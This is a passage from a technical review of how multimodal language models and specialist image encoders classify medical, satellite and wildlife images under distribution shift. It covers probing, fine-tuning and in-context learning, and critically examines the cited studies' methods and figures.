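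The specialists also had little training data, only about 465 images at a time. Results depend on how a team adapts a model, too. *In-Context Learning for Data-Efficient Diabetic Retinopathy Detection via Multimodal Foundation Models* reports 84.9% accuracy for RETFound on IDRiD, whereas Nouyed and colleagues got 77.1% by fine-tuning it. That earlier study measured Gemini 1.5 Pro at 64.1% zero-shot, below the 67% a model would get by calling every eye diseased. Gemini 3 Flash reached 88.5% with a plain prompt, so general models have improved a lot on this task.

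### When the hospital outweighs the disease

Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, tested more directly whether models look past the hospital. Each question involved three pieces of tissue:

1. The reference shows, for example, a tumour from hospital A.
2. The correct match shows a tumour from hospital B.
3. The wrong match shows normal tissue from hospital A.

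Each model has to decide which of two images is more similar to a reference image. Specialist encoders picked the image whose feature vector was closer to the reference's, while multimodal language models were given all three images. A score well below the 50% expected by chance means a model tends to match the hospital instead of the tissue.

The five pathology encoders scored 63% to 69% on lung cancer slides when all the tissue came from the same source, but 18% to 44% on slides from three sources. The six multimodal language models scored 47% to 59% across the three sources. On lymph-node slides from two hospitals, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best with 73%, and the best pathology encoder reached 64%.

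The results suggest that the language models are less easily misled by staining and scanners, but their advantage was less consistent than the paper's title implies. On a third dataset, the best language model beat the best encoder by only one point (58% to 57%). On the lymph-node slides, GPT-5 Nano scored 59%, which was worse than three of the five encoders. Even the best score on the lung slides was not far above chance.

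The comparison also favoured the language models because the prompt told them to ignore staining and other technical differences. With a shorter prompt that left this out, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 70.5% to 66.8% on the lymph-node slides, still ahead of every pathology encoder. An encoder can't take such an instruction, but a classifier trained on its features could learn to ignore the staining. The test didn't require a diagnosis from any model. It shows that differences between hospitals strongly affect the distances between feature vectors, but it doesn't show that the encoders lack information about the disease.

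Evidence on different groups of patients is mixed. In *New frontiers in radiologic interpretation*, GPT-4o was right on all three attempts for 69.6% of X-rays showing a collapsed lung in patients over 12, but for only 20.8% in younger children. The study included just 24 young children, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs* reports that ChatGPT-5, a newer model, classified 30% to 50% of children's X-rays showing a collapsed lung as normal, depending on the prompt.

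The evidence on skin tone is more encouraging. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* found no systematic decline in performance on darker skin. In the study by Haupt and colleagues, differences between men and women were mostly small, but among patients without an enlarged heart, Gemini correctly cleared 49% of men and 41% of women.

### Checking whether two scans line up

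The diagnostic studies above tested no models newer than GPT-5.5. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (Callaghan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but on a different task. Doctors and researchers often combine two scans of the same brain, such as an MRI scan, which shows anatomy, and a PET scan, which shows biological activity. Software aligns the scans, and a person then checks the alignment by eye. The study tested whether models could do this check, so a high score doesn't show that a model can recognise disease.

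The team took 52 correctly aligned MRI-PET pairs and made a misaligned copy of each by shifting or rotating the PET scan, giving 104 cases. They showed the pairs either with outlines of brain structures from the MRI scan drawn over the PET scan or with a half-transparent MRI scan laid over it. The table gives zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with one aligned and one misaligned example in the prompt. Chance is 50%.

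| Model | Outlines, zero-shot | Outlines, two examples | Overlay, zero-shot | Overlay, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 57.7% | 63.5% | 67.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 50.0% | 54.8% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 68.3% | 74.0% | 70.2% | 81.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 75.0% | 79.8% | 72.1% | 89.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 74.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 97.1% |
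| MedGemma 1.5, not fine-tuned | 50.0% | 53.8% | 50.0% | 52.9% |

Only the newest frontier models did well in most of these settings, and GPT-6 Astra was the strongest overall. It scored 91.3% without examples on pairs of different MRI scans shown as overlays. But with outlines, also without examples, it missed just over half of the misaligned pairs, though it raised no false alarms.

Synthetic errors may differ from those that alignment software makes, so the team added 30 real failures and 10 successes. GPT-6 Astra scored between 80% and 90%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash between 80% and 93%. A model that always answered "misaligned" would score 75%, so these scores are only 5 to 18 points above that baseline.

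Callaghan and colleagues also trained two models that a hospital could run on its own computers, MedGemma and a small image network called ResNet-18. They used MRI-PET pairs with outlines, from up to 1,006 people. Both eventually exceeded 98% on new pairs of the same kind, compared with 87.5% for the best frontier model. Scans from fewer than 100 people were probably enough to match the frontier models, since the local models fell short only with the smallest training sets.

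The advantage did not carry over when the same scans were shown as overlays. The fine-tuned MedGemma called every pair aligned and so scored 50%, and ResNet-18 also did poorly. Both did reasonably well on outlines with a different type of MRI scan, but they got worse at this as the training set grew. The team did not test frontier models on that combination. A hospital with one fixed checking procedure might therefore prefer a local model, which also keeps patients' scans in the building. On this evidence, a frontier model looks like the better choice where the scans and displays vary.

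### From accuracy to clinical usefulness

Of the diagnostic studies, *DALPHIN* comes closest to clinical work because pathologists and models answered the same questions about the same cases. But both had only selected regions and a low-resolution overview of each slide, and the study included only cases that a pathologist could diagnose from standard stains alone. In routine work, a pathologist examines the whole slide, knows the patient's history and can order further tests. A model that matches pathologists under the study's restrictions might not help them in practice.

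*MedGemma Technical Report* includes a small test of clinical decisions, though it involves writing reports rather than classifying images. A single radiologist, who knew which reports came from the model, compared MedGemma's reports on 306 chest X-rays with the original ones. The radiologist judged that 81% of MedGemma's reports would lead to the same or a better decision and the other 19% to a worse one. These percentages don't show how serious the consequences of the worse decisions would have been.

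A stronger test would compare doctors working with and without a model on consecutive patients, and measure missed disease, unnecessary follow-up tests and time spent. The consequences of a model's errors would depend heavily on how doctors used it. GPT-5.4 rarely raises an alarm on chest X-rays, so it would cause little extra work, but doctors who relied on it to catch oedema would miss nearly every case. Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch nearly every case but send most healthy patients for another look. Haupt and colleagues conclude that none of the three models they tested is suitable for reading chest X-rays on its own.

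## Why can a model trail its own image encoder, and does more training help?

LLaVA-1.5 gets its image features from CLIP, yet in 2024 tests it classified ordinary web photographs far less accurately than CLIP. Experiments on LLaVA indicate that most of the necessary information reaches the language model, but the model often fails to turn it into the right class name, apparently because many of those names were rare in its training data. This may not fully explain the gap on medical images, where newer experiments also find weak image features. Fine-tuning on labelled images closes much of the gap, and in one set of tests the improvement carried over to camera locations and drawing styles absent from the fine-tuning data.

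### Ruling out explanations for LLaVA's low score

Zhang, Unell and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 what type of object each ImageNet photograph showed. Its answer contained the correct class name for 22.8% of the photographs, while the CLIP model that supplies its features scored 74.8%. The comparison favours CLIP, which chose from a list of the 1,000 classes, while LLaVA had no list because the names did not fit into its input. But the gap was wider on Flowers102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, where the list did fit and LLaVA scored 10.2% to CLIP's 76.0%.

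The team then tested possible causes one at a time, starting with the prompt. Two other wordings of the question gave 19.7% and 21.6% on ImageNet. Asking LLaVA to think step by step raised its flower score from 10.2% to 18.1%, still far below CLIP's.

Shorter class lists narrowed the gap more. When the researchers cut the ImageNet list to 100 random classes, always including the correct one, LLaVA scored 46.6% and CLIP 92.7%. With only two classes, the scores were 94.3% and 99.8%. The gap shrank from 46 points to less than 6, but LLaVA still made more than 20 times as many errors as CLIP, so long lists can't fully explain the gap.

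LLaVA might also recognise an object but describe it in words that don't match the label. Probability scoring avoids that problem and raised accuracy to 35.3%, or 47.6% with the correction for names that are likely even without a picture. The higher figure closes nearly half of the gap to CLIP, leaving 27 points that need another explanation. The way a model gives its answer therefore matters more than the paper's emphasis on training data suggests.

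Information about the class could also get lost in the language model. The researchers froze LLaVA and trained a linear probe on its last-layer features using ImageNet's training labels, and the probe reached 77.1%. A linear probe trained on CLIP's own features with the same labels reached 85.2%. This is a fairer comparison than CLIP's zero-shot score of 74.8%, because both probes learned from labels. The probe on LLaVA's features is about 8 points less accurate, so some of the information is lost, or at least becomes harder for a linear probe to find, but most of it survives.

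On the flower dataset, LLaVA's written answers named only 5.9% of the flowers without a list of options. A probe on the last token before the answer identified 94.5%, so the information was present when the model chose its first word.

The researchers tested one last possible cause, the training objective, before turning to the data. LLaVA learns to predict text, whereas a specialist usually learns through the cross-entropy loss over a fixed set of classes. When the researchers fine-tuned only LLaVA's connector on ImageNet, using the class names as the text to predict, accuracy rose to 85.7%. This matches the accuracy of the probe on CLIP's features, so predicting text is evidently a good enough way to learn these classes. The paper also calls the fine-tuned models state-of-the-art classifiers, which is too generous because the best ImageNet specialist in the later tests by Kisel and colleagues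 scored 90.1%.

### How often a class name appeared in training

Zhang, Unell and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet class name occurred in LLaVA-1.5's public training data. The model scored 82.7% on classes named more than 10,000 times and 3.0% on classes named fewer than 10 times.

Across all 1,000 classes, the Spearman correlation between frequency and accuracy, which compares the two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.76. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the data, was only 0.35. A likely reason for the gap is that some names are thousands of times more common than others while accuracy can't pass 100%, so each extra occurrence helps less than the one before. The low Pearson correlation is also evidence against the paper's remark that performance improves linearly with more data.

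Rare classes are probably not inherently harder to recognise, because CLIP's accuracy on the same classes was almost unrelated to their frequency in LLaVA's data (Spearman correlation of −0.13). LLaVA's own accuracy also stopped correlating with that frequency (−0.02) after fine-tuning on ImageNet, where all classes have similar numbers of images.

Two other factors could still inflate the 0.76 correlation. Names that are common in LLaVA's data are probably also common in the much larger text corpus used to train its language model, so the correlation alone doesn't establish which exposure mattered. The scoring rule also required the exact class name, so a model that answers "dog" for a rare breed gets no credit, and some of the correlation may reflect a preference for everyday words over specific ones.

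The fine-tuning experiments are stronger evidence, because they changed the training data directly. In one, GPT-4 wrote a short caption containing the class name for each training image, and the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA on these captions. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA scored 5.9% on flowers and 0.0% on 196 car models. Training on the captions raised these scores to 92.0% and 85.4%, while training on bare labels raised them to 97.6% and 90.4%. LLaVA can evidently learn a class name from almost any text that pairs the name with a suitable picture, though plain labels work slightly better.

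These findings all come from a 2023 model. In tests by Kisel and colleagues, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL came much closer to matching contrastive encoders, as one would expect if broader training data fixed the problem. Nobody outside the companies can repeat the frequency count for models whose training data are secret.

### Does the same explanation fit specialised images?

Zhang, Li and colleagues make a similar claim about the medical, molecular and satellite images in their broad comparison. They consider three possible causes of failure: the model might misunderstand the class names, its image features might be too poor, or it might be unable to connect good features with names it understands. They settle on the third, which they call a "mapping deficiency", largely by ruling out the other two, so their conclusion depends on how firmly they ruled those out.

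To test for misunderstanding, the researchers wrote longer prompts for nine medical and molecular datasets. These prompts explained the field, specified the expertise to apply and described every class. Average accuracy changed little for most models, so they concluded that misunderstanding was not the main problem.

The averages don't show how much scores rose or fell on individual datasets. LLaVA's score rose from 36.3% to 62.1% on the skin lesions of HAM10000 but fell by 17.6 points on CT scans for COVID-19. In the 2024 version of the study, GPT-4V's score fell from 44.1% to 2.3% on one set of molecular diagrams. That set has two classes, so 2.3% almost certainly means that most answers named neither of them. The longer prompts seem to have changed how some models answered as well as what they understood.

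The 2025 table also appears to mix model versions. It compares the long-prompt scores of GPT-4V and Gemini Pro from 2024 with the ordinary scores of the newer GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, so it shows Gemini losing 16.1 points on HAM10000. This loss is an artefact of comparing two different models, since Gemini Pro scored 41.0% with either prompt in the earlier version.

A second experiment tested reading comprehension. GPT-4o wrote questions about the prompts, other models answered them, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 10. Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2-VL averaged between 9 and 10, while shuffled answers averaged between 1.3 and 3. This shows that the models could follow the prompt, but a model can repeat that melanomas have irregular borders without being able to recognise one in an image. The questions may also have been easy, since GPT-2, a small text-only model from 2019, averaged up to 6.7.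 Models do sometimes misread prompts. In tests by Han and colleagues, GPT-4V took "active" to refer to physical motion.

### What the probe scores can support

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested CLIP's image features by training a linear probe on them for several of the difficult datasets. The table compares the probe's accuracy with zero-shot scores and with the best earlier result the study cites for each dataset.

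| Dataset | CLIP with probe | CLIP zero-shot | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro | Best earlier result cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans, COVID-19 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 93.0% |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 97.0% | 0.0% | 23.9% | 39.0% | 95.5% |
| HAM10000 | 84.0% | 21.9% | 53.0% | 41.0% | 96.5% |
| NIH-Chest | 74.0% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 7.8% | 29.4% |
| fMoW | 100.0% | 21.1% | 22.0% | 26.8% | 38.0% |
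| Molecular diagrams (assay) | 76.0% | 29.2% | 42.1% | 50.5% | 82.1% |

The researchers conclude that poor features are unlikely to be the bottleneck. Taken at face value, the scores show that CLIP's features contain much more information about these classes than its zero-shot answers reflect. But the probe was trained on labelled images from the target dataset, which the zero-shot models never had. Its score measures what can be extracted from the features with labels, and a model without labels may be unable to find the same pattern.

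CLIP also stands in for GPT-4V and Gemini, whose encoders are not public. The 2024 version argues that most modern models extract features at least as well as CLIP. That is plausible for everyday photographs, but nobody has checked it for tissue slides or X-rays in these two models. The 2025 version adds that the encoders of open models perform comparably to CLIP, but its table reports results only for CLIP.

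Two of the probe scores are hard to believe. The probe gets a perfect score on fMoW, which has 62 overlapping kinds of land use, but the best result the study cites for that dataset is 38.0%. On NIH-Chest, the probe scores 74.0%, while the CLIP encoder that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on one X-ray direction and tested on the other reached only about 12%. The probe's training data may have included some of the test images, or other images of the same places and patients. Either would make the features look better than they are.

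Camelyon17, which is missing from the table, supports the claim better. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP encoder that did far better than the zero-shot model on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data, although fine-tuning may have improved the features themselves.

A larger encoder doesn't reliably help either. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested CLIP models of several sizes on five datasets, and the larger ones did worse on TerraIncognita's camera-trap images and on pictures of car interiors.

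### When the features are the problem

If an encoder gives two different pictures nearly the same features, the language model has little information for telling them apart. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) finds such pairs by looking for images that CLIP encodes alike but an encoder trained without text does not. Adejumo and colleagues adapted this method for their satellite benchmark, on which the models missed details that people could see. LLaVA may miss somewhat less than these pairs suggest, because it receives a separate feature for each of 576 image patches instead of CLIP's single summary vector.

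In other cases, an encoder's output reflects a change in the image but the model's answer does not. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) probes the encoders of six open models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, on 83 images chosen because Qwen3-VL had responded very little to changes in them. The probes distinguished the altered versions from the originals 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Probing the models' own encoders avoids using CLIP as a stand-in, but the sample is small, and detecting an alteration is a different task from recognising a class.

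The strongest evidence for weak features comes from medicine. In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced class information through 14 open medical models, including three versions of MedGemma, by training a small probe after every layer. They used breast ultrasounds, lung CT scans with and without COVID-19, and chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia. Probe accuracy barely changed in the connector. In the language model, it sometimes stayed level, sometimes declined, and sometimes dropped and then recovered. The paper lists information loss in the connector as one of four main failures, which fits poorly with its measurements.

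Zhu and colleagues then compared three ways of using the labelled images. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma 1.5.

| Method | Breast ultrasound | COVID-19 CT scans | Children's chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model to write the label | 89.3% | 83.7% | 70.0% |
| Train a probe on the image encoder | 86.0% | 81.3% | 69.9% |
| Train the image encoder itself with cross-entropy | 93.3% | 89.1% | 85.2% |

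Training the encoder itself gave the best results, leading by 15 points on the X-rays. Its lead on breast images, 93.3% to 89.3%, is less certain. All the breast scores in the study are multiples of two-thirds of a point, which suggests about 150 test images, so the lead would be only six images. For ShizhenGPT, another medical model, training the encoder raised X-ray accuracy from 73.7% to 88.3% but made no difference on the CT scans.

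Zhu and colleagues blame the text-prediction objective for the weaker features. Text prediction worked as well as cross-entropy on ImageNet, but Zhang, Unell and colleagues kept CLIP's encoder frozen with both objectives, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. In the medical study, too, fine-tuning the model to write labels did about as well as a probe on the encoder. The large gains came only when cross-entropy training changed the encoder.

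One explanation for the two studies' different results is that CLIP's features already separate most ImageNet classes, so LLaVA only had to learn the names, while children's X-rays are much rarer on the web and require better features as well as better naming. The training objective may still matter, because letting text prediction adjust the encoder changed average scores by less than half a point in the two models tested. But those runs trained only small sets of added weights, and training more of the encoder might have helped more.

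The order of the input might also contribute to the gap. In these language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and the picture usually comes before the question. Zhu and colleagues point out that the question therefore can't affect how the model processes the picture. Putting the question first would be an easy test of how much this matters.

### An information-theoretic account

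Oh and colleagues try to describe the effect of distribution shift in general, without tracing it to one part of the model. They start from mutual information, which measures how much a query tells us about the answer:

$$I(X; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a model gives the same answer to every picture, the answer doesn't depend on the picture, so the mutual information is zero.

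Some tasks allow more varied answers than others, so raw mutual information is not comparable between them. Oh and colleagues therefore subtract the mutual information between the query and the correct answer *Y*. With $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, they call the result effective mutual information, or EMI:

$$\text{EMI} = I(X; \hat{Y}) - I(X; Y)$$

The damage from a shift is the EMI on familiar data minus the EMI on the new data. Oh and colleagues prove an upper limit for this loss. In the simpler version of the theorem, the pictures and questions may change, but the right answer to any given query stays the same, and so does the relation between pictures and questions. Then

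$$\text{loss} \leq \hat{H}\left(\sqrt{D_v} + \sqrt{D_t}\right) + 8\Delta^{1/4}$$

$D_v$ measures how much the new pictures differ from the familiar ones, and $D_t$ does the same for the text. $\hat{H}$ is the largest value, over all queries, of the uncertainty in the correct answer plus the uncertainty in the model's answer. Δ measures how much the model's overall mix of answers differs from the correct mix, on both familiar and new data. The possible damage grows with the visual shift, the text shift and the model's existing errors.

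They tested the theory on four versions of LLaVA with 61 shifts, including blurred pictures, typing errors and translated questions. A GPT-4 judge compared each answer with a reference answer. The share of answers it preferred to the reference correlated with the estimated EMI (Spearman 0.65 to 0.79 for artificial shifts and 0.46 to 0.72 for natural ones). The estimated loss also correlated with the theoretical limit (Pearson 0.75 and 0.57).

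These correlations suggest that the theory ranks shifts in roughly the right order, but they don't show that the limit is close to the actual loss. The fourth root in the last term can make the limit very loose. If Δ is only 0.0001, that term alone is 0.8. On a balanced two-class test, a perfect model and one that ignores the picture differ in EMI by log 2, or about 0.69, so a limit of 0.8 would be uninformative.

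EMI can also miss a kind of classification error that the tests did not cover because they used open-ended questions. Suppose a model separates tumour from normal tissue perfectly but always swaps the two names. Its answers depend on the picture exactly as much as the correct answers do, so its EMI is zero, like a perfect model's, even though its accuracy is 0%. Swapped names are an extreme case of the mapping deficiency that Zhang, Li and colleagues propose. The theory links EMI to answer quality only when a model's answers are already close to the correct ones, which these are not.

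### Training on labels without losing other skills

Training LLaVA on more labelled images should help, since missing examples explain much of its weakness, but this training can damage other abilities. Zhang, Unell and colleagues built a test of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about objects in ImageNet photographs, such as which region an animal comes from. GPT-4 generated the questions from Wikipedia pages. To answer, a model has to recognise the object and know something about it. After fine-tuning on ImageNet labels alone, LLaVA's score fell from 38.0% to 30.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

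Mixing the ImageNet labels with LLaVA's original instruction data solved this problem. The mixed model scored 84.4% on ImageNet and 49.8% on the new questions, and its score on a separate test of reading text in images hardly changed. Someone who needs only a classifier may not care about losing other skills, but those skills are a main reason to choose a multimodal language model.

Broad training in a field adds little once a model is fine-tuned on labelled images of the exact task. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned medical models and the general models they came from on the same three datasets. Three medical versions of Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.6 to 1.4 points higher on average than the original. The first 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 1.7 points lower than Gemma 3, and MedGemma 1.5 scored 1.2 points higher. MedGemma's zero-shot gains on unfamiliar X-ray collections are much larger, which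 is compatible with these results because a model without labels has to rely on its earlier training.

### Labels or reasoning chains?

A written explanation could teach a model more than a label does, because it can name the features to look for, such as the shape of an animal's ears. Those features might stay the same when the background changes. Xu, Wang and colleagues tested this idea on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and TerraIncognita in *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLMs for Domain Generalization* (2026).

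They had GPT-4o write an explanation for each image without seeing the correct label. Each explanation, or reasoning chain, contained a summary, a description of the picture, the reasoning, a self-check and a conclusion. They then fine-tuned two sizes of the open model InternVL3 on all but one domain of a dataset and tested them on the left-out domain. The table gives the average accuracy over the left-out domains.

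| Training | TerraIncognita, 2B | TerraIncognita, 8B | Office-Home, 2B | Office-Home, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0.2% | 46.8% | 3.4% | 85.1% |
| Labels only | 66.5% | 66.7% | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| Reasoning chains only | 66.0% | 64.6% | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| Combined method | 70.9% | 70.7% | 91.1% | 91.7% |

Training on reasoning chains alone did slightly worse than training on labels in all four cases. A chain contains many words that have little to do with the class, such as those describing the background or the camera angle, and the model has to learn to predict all of them. After training on chains, the 8-billion-parameter model gave the right class a probability above 75% for 86.3% of the class tokens in its training data, compared with 92.2% after training on labels.

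The combined method trains on both tasks at once. For an image *x* with label *y* and a chain of *T* tokens $r_1, \ldots, r_T$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y \mid x, q_{\text{label}}) - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(r_t \mid r_{<t}, x, q_{\text{reason}})$$

where the two *q* terms are the prompts that ask for a label or for an explanation. Dividing by *T* stops long chains from dominating the training. In later rounds, the model writes its own explanations, and the researchers keep those that end in the correct label. These are simpler than GPT-4o's and easier for the model to learn.

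On TerraIncognita, the combined method beat training on labels by about 4 points. The explanations may not account for the whole gain, because the method adds three further rounds of training. A model trained on labels for just as long would be a fairer comparison. The filter checks only the conclusion, so faulty reasoning can pass if it ends in the right answer.

Zero-shot scores can be misleading. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.2% zero-shot on TerraIncognita, where random guessing would give 10%. Xu and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's poor ability to follow instructions. After fine-tuning on labels, it matched the larger model.

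### Do the gains survive in new domains?

Results on TerraIncognita are direct evidence that training on labels can help. Labels from three camera locations raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at the fourth by an average of 20 points. Even this small model, once fine-tuned, did better than GPT-4o, which scored 60.5% on the same dataset without fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned CLIP model that Xu and colleagues list scored 63.3%, about 3 points less than InternVL3 trained on labels. That CLIP model is far smaller than either version of InternVL3, so the difference could come from size rather than model type.

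The average also covers a wide range of scores. With the combined method, the larger model scored 81.7% at the easiest location and 61.4% at the hardest. All four locations are in the southwestern United States and share the same ten classes, so the shift between them is fairly mild.

Gains from fine-tuning have not always held up under larger changes in the images. The CLIP adapter that Santamaria and colleagues trained on Serengeti animals did worse than plain CLIP on one set of American images, and the MedGemma model that Callaghan and colleagues trained on outlined scans failed on overlays of the same scans. It is therefore better to test fine-tuned models on whole sites, scanners or display formats held out of training, because a random split of the same images would not reveal either failure.

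## How much do labelled examples in the prompt help?

In in-context learning, a user puts a few labelled images in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model's weights. In tests where the examples came from the same source as the test images, this raised the accuracy of some large proprietary models by almost 40 points, but many small open models gained little or got worse. A user can also train a simple classifier on top of a contrastive encoder with the same labelled images, which is often about as accurate and takes much less compute to run.

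### What a model could learn from examples

A minimal prompt for classifying skin lesions could contain:

1. A picture of a lesion, followed by "Choices: melanoma, mole. Answer: melanoma."
2. A picture of another lesion, followed by "Choices: melanoma, mole. Answer: mole."
3. The new picture, followed by "Choices: melanoma, mole. Answer:"

The model then completes the last line. Jindal, Pal and Chowdhury (2026), in *Instruction Distillation*, define the task as choosing the most probable class given the examples and the new image. For *K* examples with images $x_1, \ldots, x_K$ and labels $y_1, \ldots, y_K$, this is

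$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c P_\theta(c \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_K, y_K, x)$$

The examples could help in several ways. The model may learn the answer format, and so stop giving answers that aren't on the list. It may learn how common each label is, which helps if it would otherwise give the same answer nearly every time. Or it may learn what the classes look like, for instance that an uneven border often means melanoma. Only the last of these makes the model better at recognising lesions. Three experiments can help tell them apart:

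- Shuffle the labels among the examples. The format and the label frequencies stay the same, but the labels no longer match the pictures. If accuracy doesn't change, the model wasn't using the link between them.
- Replace the example images with blank ones. If accuracy doesn't change, the model was learning only from the text.
- Replace the class names with meaningless ones, such as "A" and "B". The model can't use what it already knows about melanomas, so accuracy above chance has to come from the examples. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) takes this approach, with three classes and three examples of each.

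### Two to eight examples

Zhang, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini two, four or eight examples from the same distribution as the test images. They first simplified the tasks by splitting each dataset's classes and domains into two balanced groups, so the zero-shot scores are not comparable with those in their main results. On NIH-Chest, for example, GPT-4 scored 63.4% in the simplified test and 9.8% in the main one. Most of the simplified tasks seem to have had two classes, in which case random guessing would score 50%.

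| Dataset | GPT-4, none | 2 | 4 | 8 | Gemini, none | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOVFour (chest X-rays) | 45.3% | 68.8% | 83.1% | 84.3% | 74.2% | 87.0% | 84.2% | 79.8% |
| CT-XCOV (chest CT scans) | 50.0% | 47.1% | 65.8% | 59.1% | 54.3% | 57.1% | 61.5% | 81.3% |
| NIH-Chest (X-rays) | 63.4% | 63.4% | 72.0% | 73.6% | 58.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% | 69.3% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 54.4% | 64.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% | 53.3% | 70.8% | 65.6% | 75.6% |
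| Camelyon17 (tissue) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 45.2% | 53.2% | 50.5% | 58.5% | 50.4% |
| iWildCam (wildlife) | 64.2% | 72.8% | 89.0% | 92.7% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

The largest gain was GPT-4's on XCOVFour, from 45.3% to 84.3%. Gemini improved from 53.3% to 75.6% on HAM10000. On Camelyon17, both models improved slightly with four examples but fell below their zero-shot scores with eight. On three sets of molecular diagrams, the effect of eight examples ranged from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 7.

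Accuracy in the table does not always rise with more examples, although the paper describes a consistent upward trend. Gemini did best on XCOVFour with two examples, and its score on HAM10000 fell between two and four examples before rising again.

Zhang, Li and colleagues see the gains as further evidence that the models lacked a link between image features and class names. That is plausible, but some of the improvement could come from learning the answer format. In the main test, GPT-4 scored 19.0% on the four classes of XCOVFour, below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its answers may not have matched any class. Two examples raised its score by 23.5 points, perhaps partly because more of its answers were valid. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would show how much of the gain comes from learning the format.

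### Hundreds of examples

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Jiang, Irvin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with far longer prompts, which held up to almost 2,000 examples, balanced across classes. The table shows seven of the paper's ten classification datasets. "Best" is the highest score across the numbers of examples tested.

| Dataset | Classes | GPT-4o, none | GPT-4o, best | Gemini, none | Gemini, best |
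|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 7 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 33.3% | 56.5% |
| FIVES (retinal photographs) | 4 | 31.7% | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.0% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | 2 | 77.0% | 90.0% | 71.0% | 83.0% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife) | 9 | 29.3% | 59.3% | 59.6% | 66.7% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 10 | 55.4% | 84.2% | 36.2% | 74.2% |
| UC Merced (aerial) | 21 | 91.0% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 98.6% |
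| Molecular diagrams | 2 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 48.0% | 55.5% |

Across all ten datasets, both models gained an average of 17 points. This average is somewhat too high because the team used the test images to choose the best number of examples. The gains of 5.0 and 7.5 points on the molecular diagrams could easily be due to chance, since there were only 200 test images.

Gemini's accuracy usually rose by a similar amount each time the number of examples grew tenfold. The team measured this rate by fitting a line from the zero-shot score $s_0$, with *N* for the number of examples:

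$$\text{score} \approx s_0 + b \log_{10}(N + 1)$$

Gemini's *b* was 20.6 points on EuroSAT and 6.9 on HAM10000. GPT-4o was less predictable. On many datasets its accuracy dropped sharply when the first examples were added, then recovered. On Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, its *b* was −3.7 even though its best score was 11 points above its zero-shot score.

Most of Gemini's improvement came after the first few examples. On EuroSAT, the first ten examples provided about 7 of the 38 points gained, and on FIVES, the first 20 provided about 2 of the 29. A model should need only a handful of examples to learn the answer format, so the later gains are good evidence that Gemini was learning what the classes look like. However, a longer prompt is more likely to include a near match for the test image, which could explain part of these gains.

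Some of the benefit doesn't require human labels. The team first asked Gemini about one TerraIncognita image at a time and then added 49 other images to the prompt. Unlabelled images raised accuracy by 3.0 points when they came from a single class and by 6.5 when they came from all the classes. Labelling those images with Gemini's own guesses raised the gain to 12.0 points. The main results came from requests that contained several test images, so even the "none" columns may include some of this effect.

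Two open models, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, did not benefit from examples at all.

### Examples of cancer tissue

Shortly before that study, in late 2023, *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images* (Ferber, Wölflein et al., 2024) tested GPT-4V on small patches of stained tissue, with up to ten labelled examples per class. Most tests used the labelled images that looked most like the test image, with the same number from each class, so GPT-4V couldn't find the answer by counting labels.

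On PatchCamelyon, a set of lymph-node patches with and without breast cancer, accuracy rose from 60.0% without examples to 88.3% with ten per class. On MHIST, a set of images of two kinds of colon polyp, it rose from 56.7% to 83.3%. With randomly chosen examples, the final accuracy was 75.0% on PatchCamelyon and 73.3% on MHIST.

On PatchCamelyon, GPT-4V without examples identified every tumour patch but also labelled 80% of the normal patches as tumour. With ten examples per class, it identified 80% of the normal patches and still nearly all the tumour patches. The examples must have helped it use the content of the images. If they had only shown that the two labels are equally common, it could have answered "normal" more often, but it would have had no better way to pick out which patches were normal.

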